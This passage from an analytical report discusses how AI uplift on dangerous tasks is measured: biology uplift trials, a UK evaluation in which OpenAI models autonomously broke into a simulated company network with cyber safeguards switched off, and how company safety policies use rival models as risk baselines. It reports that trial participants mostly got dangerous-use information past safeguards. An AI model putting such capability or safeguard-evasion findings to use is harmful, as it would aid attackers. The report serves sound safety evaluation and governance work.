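Trial results are also averages, but the danger may come from a few unusually capable and determined people. If AI helped only the best 2% of participants to finish the task, the average would barely change, but that help could account for most of the added risk.

### Novices or experts?

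Most company thresholds concern people with little training, usually on the grounds that there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass-casualty attack. A population with 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists would then contain 100 untrained potential attackers and 0.1 trained ones. For the two groups to pose equal risk, a trained attacker would have to be a thousand times as likely to succeed, assuming equal damage.

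That ratio is large but not absurd, since an untrained person's chance may be close to zero. Experts might also cause more damage, and some real attackers have been experts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

Experts may also benefit from AI sooner. They know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, while Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to do either. If so, a trial that uses novices' success as the warning sign will detect the risk late. But experts already know much of what AI could tell them, so they may have less to gain. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. AI might add little to an expert's routine work but a lot to work that requires a neighbouring specialty.

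The case for testing experts is therefore strong, but they are scarce and differ widely in skill. A crossover trial reduces both problems by comparing each expert with themselves. Each person does one task with AI and another of similar difficulty without it, in random order. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs a quarter as many people as one that puts them in separate groups with and without AI. However, people who use AI first may apply what they learned from it to the second task.

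The random order is essential. In the Amazon study, one group wrote plans without AI on the first day and improved them with AI on the second. No group spent a second day improving its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time. METR expects trials with experts to be harder for another reason, which is that success is much less clear in research nobody has done before than in a novice's attempt at a known procedure.

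### What counts as "significant" uplift

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared the biological thresholds of six companies. The thresholds used words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" to describe the uplift that would trigger action, and the Forum acknowledged that developers had to judge for themselves what these words meant. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same trial result without either breaking its policy.

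Statistical significance doesn't show how much the AI helps, because it also depends on the size of the trial. A rise in the success rate from 6% to 6.3% would be significant with 100,000 people per arm, but a doubling from 6% to 12% usually would not be with 76.

Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for testing many measures, and equals at least 10% of the measure's range. The difference must meet both conditions when people write a plan from scratch and again when they revise one. Fixing this rule in advance is an improvement because a company can't change the meaning of "material" after seeing the results.

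But the requirement to pass in both situations means a model could greatly help people starting from scratch and still not count. The 10% rule also suits catastrophic outcomes poorly. On a probability scale of 0 to 100%, it requires a rise of ten percentage points, so an increase in the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 9% would not qualify. Across 100 attempts at an attack that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded, that increase would mean 8,000 more expected deaths.

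## What have trials of AI help with dangerous tasks found?

The first uplift trials asked people to plan biological attacks on paper, and neither of the two best known found a statistically significant effect. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people write plans either without AI or with one of two models. Compared with the plans written without AI, those written with one model scored slightly higher and those written with the other scored slightly lower. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the results partly reflect those refusals.

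OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, answers from participants with access to GPT-4 were more accurate by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Developers have since replaced GPT-4 several times, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

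### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Active Site trial tested hands-on work in the summer of 2025 and was the largest trial of its kind when Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. The main outcome was whether novices could complete three tasks over eight weeks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, so the raw result is very weak evidence about whether AI helped.

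| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed all three tasks, pooled model | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Succeeded at a typical task, pooled model | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The last row, the trial's most quoted figure, comes from the pooled model and predicts how much AI would help a new participant with another task of the same kind. The best estimate is that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, with an interval that runs from slightly less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

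AI made the most visible difference in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which was a significant difference. Excluding dropouts can bias a comparison, but the two arms lost almost the same number of people, 13 and 12. The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. This is reasonable evidence that AI helped with one task, although measuring several tasks gives a trial more chances to produce a significant result by luck.

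Hong and colleagues also found that people with AI got further through the work. A larger share of the AI arm succeeded at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. These 21 results are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because they are far from independent. Nobody can complete the fifth step of a task without completing the fourth, so an early lead carries through to later steps. A statistical model based on how far each person got in each task gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

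The participants' behaviour suggests why early progress so rarely led to completed tasks. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control arm, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Someone who has never handled living cells may learn more from watching another person do it than from reading even accurate instructions.

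Small gains could compound over a longer project. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be almost three times as likely to succeed (1.42³ ≈ 2.9). The trial showed no sign of such compounding, since the estimated ratio for its three-task sequence was only 1.32. AI helped little with the DNA task, and one step that remains hard can cancel the gains from the others.

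For most of the trial, the AI arm used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and other models of about the same age, which are now several generations old. Many of their mistakes were wrong DNA sequences and wrong choices of materials. These are errors of knowledge and analysis, which a better model could avoid even if its users had no more manual skill. Hong and colleagues noted that newer systems built for biology already made fewer such errors, and they warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies only to novices using mid-2025 models.

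Hong and colleagues note that the few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were small, short or both. In the Los Alamos pilot, ten people tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, some with AI and some without. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant, and wrong answers from the AI sometimes delayed them. If ten people are split evenly, the difference can be significant only if at least four more succeed with AI than without it, so the pilot's success rates provide almost no evidence about whether AI helps.

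### Why novices gained so much more on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also published in February 2026, reports a much larger effect with models from the same period. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of Active Site's estimate for a typical laboratory task, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences between the models are also an unlikely explanation, but the two trials measured different things.

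The computer study used eight sets of biology questions and problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. In most sets, participants were graded on their answers. If a model gives the right answer, a novice can copy it without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice has to turn the answer into a physical result, usually through a series of steps that must all work. Failing to recognise a bad answer there may waste a week of work, rather than lose one mark as it would on a test.

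Part of the gap arises because the ratio depends on how often people succeed without AI. Accuracy in the computer study rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points. In the Active Site trial, AI raised success at growing cells by 13.5 points, but the ratio was only 1.25 because more than half of the control arm also succeeded. Even if everyone in the AI arm had grown cells, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8. A fourfold effect is possible only where at most a quarter of people succeed without help. High success without AI doesn't explain why AI made little difference on the DNA and virus tasks, where success was rare in both arms.

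The computer study also has weaknesses. Ten people, none with a science background, answered most of the question sets over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people who could program took on the longer problems, usually one each. Because so few people gave so many answers, the fourfold figure may depend on a few individuals. A few participants also found some of the test questions online, so the researchers stopped using one question set early. But an error in one of the longer problems probably reduced the advantage of having AI, because everyone received the key research paper at the start.

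Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert results. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so this doesn't mean that the novices had acquired an expert's judgment. The models often scored higher by themselves than the novices who were using them, so better training in how to use AI would probably have raised the measured uplift.

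The participants mostly used models with their ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses. Developers have changed those safeguards since the mid-2025 trial. But the finding shows that a trial with safeguards on won't necessarily give a lower result than one with them off.

Together, the two trials suggest that mid-2025 models could supply much of the knowledge a novice lacked but little of the practical skill. How much this limits the danger depends on the attacker. Practical skill may be the main obstacle for a novice working alone, but if an attacker already has that skill or can recruit people with it, the fourfold figure may be closer to what AI would add.

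### What companies have found with experts

Most of the recent company trials study people who already have laboratory skills. Few companies run such trials. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with a trial of this kind. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

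The people with Claude did notably better, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But a trial with nine people in each group can detect only large effects. The margin of error on the difference between the groups' average scores is about one standard deviation, which is roughly the gap between an average participant and one who scores higher than five out of six others.

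Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the company's safety tests, includes a virology trial with a more demanding task. The participants were experts with PhD-level training, and those who used the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic ran two more uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, and another two for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

In the virology trial for Mythos Preview, biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The ratio of the two scores was 1.73, lower than the 1.97 for the older Opus 4.5, even though Mythos Preview is the stronger model. The ratios are hard to compare because the control groups were different people and because scores can't rise above 1. When the control group scores 0.37, the ratio can't exceed 2.7.

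Counts of serious mistakes give a better comparison between models. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, compared with 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that differences of about one failure may be due to chance or to who took part.

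Even when plans average 4.3 critical failures, the danger comes from the rare plan with none. If the failures followed the Poisson formula that describes crashes, the chance of a plan having none would be about 0.14% in a group averaging 6.6 failures and 1.4% in a group averaging 4.3. A fall of about a third in the average would therefore make a flawless plan ten times as likely. These percentages are only illustrative, because real failures probably cluster in the work of weaker participants. But they show why a trial with a few dozen people could produce no flawless plans with either model and still miss a large change in the risk.

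In the second Mythos Preview trial, participants wrote plans for a catastrophic biological attack. The graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Like the virology trial, it tested written work, and the laboratory results suggest that some of the advantage would disappear in practice. Experts would probably lose less of it than novices, since they already have the practical skills, but as of mid-2026 no published trial had tested experts with AI in a laboratory.

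This evidence predates Anthropic's later models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly uplift "well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards, but that it fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. The company said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the next version, urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with people, develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. These recommendations are reasonable because, when a model is close to a threshold, whether it crosses depends on how well it helps experts in practice, which automated tests measure only indirectly.

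In the 2025 and 2026 trials, novices using mid-2025 models gained little in the laboratory. Experts using early-2026 models wrote markedly better plans, but the plans would not have worked. There is much less public trial evidence on models released since, and the older results are better read as a minimum for how much newer models help than as an estimate.

### When the AI works alone

All of these trials compare a person who has AI with a person who does not. In hacking, current models can do the whole task themselves, so there may be no person for them to help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network it has built. The models received a general goal and no human help.

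Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, give these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which shows with 95% confidence that its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Many headlines used the $50 figure, but the median is a fairer guide to the cost of an attack.

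The network, called Zero Energy, imitates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. In earlier tests, the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. This time it left none, and the two Astra models found their own way in. They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do before in its simulated networks.

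Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards, and restricts a more permissive version to approved security users.
- The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold inside.
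- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that this cuts both ways, since a smaller network has less to search but also fewer ways in.

The simulation's lack of security staff may matter most for the slower model. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing an intruder each hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would have a 45% chance of going unnoticed, and one lasting 42.6 hours would have an 11% chance. Both models succeeded in every completed run, but against these defenders the newer, faster model would succeed about four times as often. A pass rate can't show this improvement once both models pass every time, which is a good reason to report time and cost as well.

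The foothold affects what the result means for outsiders, who must first get into a network before they can take it over. If an attacker could get a foothold in one company out of ten, a model that always succeeded from there would compromise only one company in ten. The institute plans to measure the two stages separately in the next version of the network.

The result still matters because safeguards can fail, and insiders or criminals who buy stolen access start with a foothold too. The AI Security Institute also regards the results as a lower limit on what the models can do. Progress has been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier and weaker network from start to finish, and according to the institute it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

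### The price of a skilled attacker

When a model attacks alone, the natural baseline is the skilled person an attacker would otherwise have needed. An evaluator can't calculate uplift by subtracting one group's success rate from another's, and instead has to ask how much that person would charge for the same work and how many such people are willing to do it.

At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, the $168 that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost would hire a skilled specialist for about 67 minutes. To compete on price, a human would have to break into Zero Energy in about that time, which is implausible because the AI Security Institute estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours for even its earlier, easier network. The five months that the institute spent building Zero Energy, which some press coverage compared with the model's five-hour run, are not evidence of how long a human attacker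 would need.

The gap in scale is even larger. A specialist who spends 20 hours on each network and works 2,000 hours a year could attack 100 networks in that year, at a cost of $300,000. The same money would pay for nearly 1,800 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. If the model and the specialist succeed equally often, uplift in the usual sense is zero, but the number of successful attacks could rise almost 18-fold. In the formula for added harm, the AI would then increase the number of attempts without changing the chance that each one succeeds.

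This illustrates what could happen, and it probably overstates the increase for attackers who already have money and skill. They also need targets worth attacking, ways to profit and a way to avoid arrest, and cheaper hacking doesn't make these 18 times as plentiful. A full estimate would also have to subtract the attacks that defenders prevent by using the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. But the price difference understates the change for people who could never have hired a specialist, because their baseline was no attack at all.

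Researchers can measure part of the human baseline directly by timing experts on the tasks they give to models. The AI Security Institute uses this approach to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the model can complete with a given reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. A time horizon measures how much expert labour a model can replace, but an evaluator also needs to know how scarce that labour is and what the model costs to run.

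Evidence from real attacks also suggests that AI has so far made a difference mainly by lowering the price of attacks. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that AI was making attackers faster, more persistent and able to work at a larger scale for less money. They often used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But they were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked before. A trial that tested only whether AI lets people do something new would have found no uplift here.

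The report can't show how much risk AI has added, because AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in attacks overall. Some of these attackers would have broken into the same organisations by hand, and an attack counts towards marginal risk only if, without AI, it would not have happened or would have done less damage.

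## What happens when the baseline includes AI models already released?

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers who often used cheap open models. A company that releases another equally capable model can argue that the new model adds almost no risk, because attackers already have what they need. Compared with a world without AI, the same model might add a great deal of risk. Several companies' safety policies have allowed them to include other AI models in the baseline, and in some cases to weaken their safeguards as a result.

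### How the argument began

In early 2024, the US government was preparing a report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models, and researchers disagreed sharply about how dangerous these models were. One study had found that language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that such findings meant little without a comparison. They proposed a framework with six steps:

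1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They tried it on two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions.

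| | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| Existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful misuse | Many real cases, some with models tuned to depict a particular person |
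| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Added risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The conclusion about software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that part of the analysis needs redoing. The framework has lasted better, because writing down such assumptions makes it easy to see when they fail.

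Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the studies wrong. An incomplete study leaves open whether open-weight models add risk. They acknowledged that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

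The framework let analysts choose whether to compare an open-weight model with older technology, closed models, or "other relevant reference points". In a comparison with a closed model, how well that model's safeguards work matters as much as its abilities. Suppose 100 people ask a closed model for help with an attack and its safeguards stop 90 of them. An equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would raise the number who get help from 10 to 100. If the closed model's safeguards stopped only 20, the number would rise from 80 to 100.

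*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a recent proposal, gives less weight to this difference. It would scale the checks on an open-weight release to its capability relative to the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them would need only simplified tests and self-governance. This directs effort to the releases that could make the most difference. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model could be dangerous in absolute terms and still qualify for light checks because the closed models had moved further ahead. If the closed models' safeguards worked, that open-weight model might be the first to make its abilities available to everyone.

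### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

The choice between a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline can greatly change how much risk a new model appears to add. Suppose that, out of 1,000 untrained people, 10 could complete a dangerous task with the technology of 2023, 50 with the best AI model already available, and 55 with a new model. The new model enables 45 more people than the pre-AI baseline, but only five more than the post-AI baseline.

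Both figures are correct, but they help with different decisions. If nobody can withdraw the existing model, withholding the new one prevents only the last five people from succeeding, so five is the relevant number for a company deciding whether to release it. A government deciding whether the country needs better defences has to plan for all 45. A developer that reports only the smaller number leaves out the other 40. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. It recommends that developers state their baseline, publish more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

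A post-AI baseline can also change, because the developer of a closed model can quickly strengthen its safeguards, although nobody can recall an open-weight model. If a second company had weakened its own safeguards because of that closed model, it would lose its justification, but its users would still have the weaker version until the company responded.

Some companies use both baselines at different stages. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at giving novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons partly by the specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit, and gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. These baselines are fixed, so a model can reach the threshold even if rivals have already released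 similar ones. The companies consider rivals' models later, when deciding what safeguards a dangerous model needs.

### Testing gpt-oss against other open models

OpenAI applied both kinds of comparison in August 2025, when it released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, OpenAI's researchers first tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained versions of it for biology and for hacking, then tested these against other models.

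The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its High thresholds in both areas. The retrained model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other developers' open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This was a good way to use a post-AI baseline. The researchers tested a worst case, and they could download the rival models and test them directly. They also compared gpt-oss with o3, which linked the result to a fixed threshold. If gpt-oss had been above that threshold, it would have been much less reassuring to find that it was only slightly more capable than other open models. The release of gpt-oss also changed the baseline, since the next developer could compare its own model with gpt-oss.

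### What company policies allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table lists the versions in force at that time.

| Company | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards it requires |
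| Anthropic | A rival that has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards it requires |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | The level of security it recommends |
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
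| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses a threshold |

OpenAI sets the most explicit conditions. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support its claim that its safeguards are more protective.

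These conditions are useful, but they still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose its safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 40%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 45% and still be more protective than the rival. The only other limit would be OpenAI's own judgment that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and the framework doesn't define a "meaningful" increase.

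OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other developers' deployments when it makes the ordinary decision of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Only the clause on marginal risk requires OpenAI to announce an adjustment, so a comparison made at this earlier stage might attract much less attention.

Under Meta's policy, competitors' models affected whether a danger counted at all. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without it. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet the test. The wording also works poorly for probabilities. If a model raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 50%, it would account for nearly all of the risk, but the attack could still have happened without it. Williams and colleagues note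 that it is unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

Google DeepMind's narrower clause allowed less protection against theft if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. This is one of the more convincing uses of a post-AI baseline, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. The company's February 2025 policy had included a broader statement that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The later version dropped that statement but still described some protections as having much less social value unless the whole industry applied them.

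Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models in its baseline. Amazon's policy mentioned "existing tools" and gave internet search as its example, which leaves it unclear whether its baseline includes AI models. This matters because an AI system may help much more than a search engine does but only slightly more than another chatbot.

OpenAI's rules may soon change. Its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, has no clause about competitors, and it measures biological risk against the tools of 2021. But it leaves the Preparedness Framework in use. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, Astra was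 the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. The marginal-risk clause matters more for such a model, because the existing rules require safeguards even during its development.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Williams and colleagues trace how this exception grew. Under the policy from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept this wording. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US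 government to reduce it.

Unlike OpenAI's clause, this one did not require rigorous confirmation or safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also applied before the rival had built the dangerous model. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that with this kind of forecast, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. If two companies each expected the other to release a dangerous model without safeguards, both could weaken their own safeguards before either had released anything.

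The exception was part of a policy that still made a stronger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining at least its current protections against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to do alone.

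*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the update, plays down the break with the earlier policy. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That describes the old text fairly, but removing a commitment also removes the need to explain why an exception to it applies.

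The new policy makes up for some of this by requiring more disclosure. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and it must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If it finds that the industry's absolute risk is high, and defends its decision to go ahead partly on the ground that its own contribution is small, it must also describe:

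- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing them further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must also approve the report. This makes a marginal-risk argument harder to use and harder to hide, but it doesn't set a level of absolute risk at which the argument is no longer acceptable.

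Under the policy, comparisons with competitors can also require Anthropic to be more careful. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match or exceed their safety and delay until it does.

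Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when the marginal-risk argument is most tempting. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not commit to it. The burden of proof also differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI may relax only after confirming that a rival is careless, while Anthropic must delay only if it has evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful. Companies rarely know much about one another's unreleased models, so uncertainty favours caution under OpenAI's clause but leaves Anthropic free to continue under its own.

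### A baseline that rivals cannot move

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research uses a different kind of comparison. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold also applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would have without significant AI help, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

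The company uses "doubling" to mean two years' progress in one. If larger computers and better algorithms together would normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling that rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), not 18 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, since progress also depends on other things.

The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without AI help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. The July 2026 revision settled what happens when these two baselines differ. Suppose progress used to run at 100 units a year and would now have slowed to 50 without AI, but AI keeps it at 100. AI has doubled the pace, yet the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect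 the start of runaway acceleration. If it were used to measure AI's contribution, however, it would leave out half of that year's progress.

A fixed baseline has the advantage that it can't drift upwards. If the pace rose by 30% a year, it would more than double in three years (1.3³ ≈ 2.2), but it would never be double the previous year's pace. A company that compared itself with competitors speeding up at the same rate would see no acceleration.

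In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using its access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

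The two statements support each other but measure slightly different things. Well-specified tasks are only part of AI research, and AI may already have been helping during METR's comparison period, which would make the speed-up over having no AI help larger. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outside checks matter here because METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

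Under the policy, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which triggers the commitments about competitors. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any risk report on such a model if the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk.

### The case for matching a careless rival

The argument for considering competitors is that no company controls the total risk. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

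An invented example shows why this is a collective-action problem. Two companies have equally dangerous models, and the figures are expected harms per year.

| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its safeguards | 2 | 9 |
| Company drops its safeguards | 9 | 10 |

Once the rival has dropped its safeguards, the company prevents only one harm a year by keeping its own. If the safeguards are expensive, the money may seem better spent on safety research. But the rival can reason the same way. Once both have dropped their safeguards, either company would prevent only one harm a year by restoring its own, although restoring both sets would prevent eight.

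Companies can escape this only if they act together or a government makes them. Anthropic therefore favours third-party regulation of all relevant developers, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for companies to act collectively, alongside government measures, to keep safety in step with capabilities. Anthropic's requirement to report its advocacy matters because a clause that lets a company relax when others do works against such an agreement, unless the company also uses its position to press for one.

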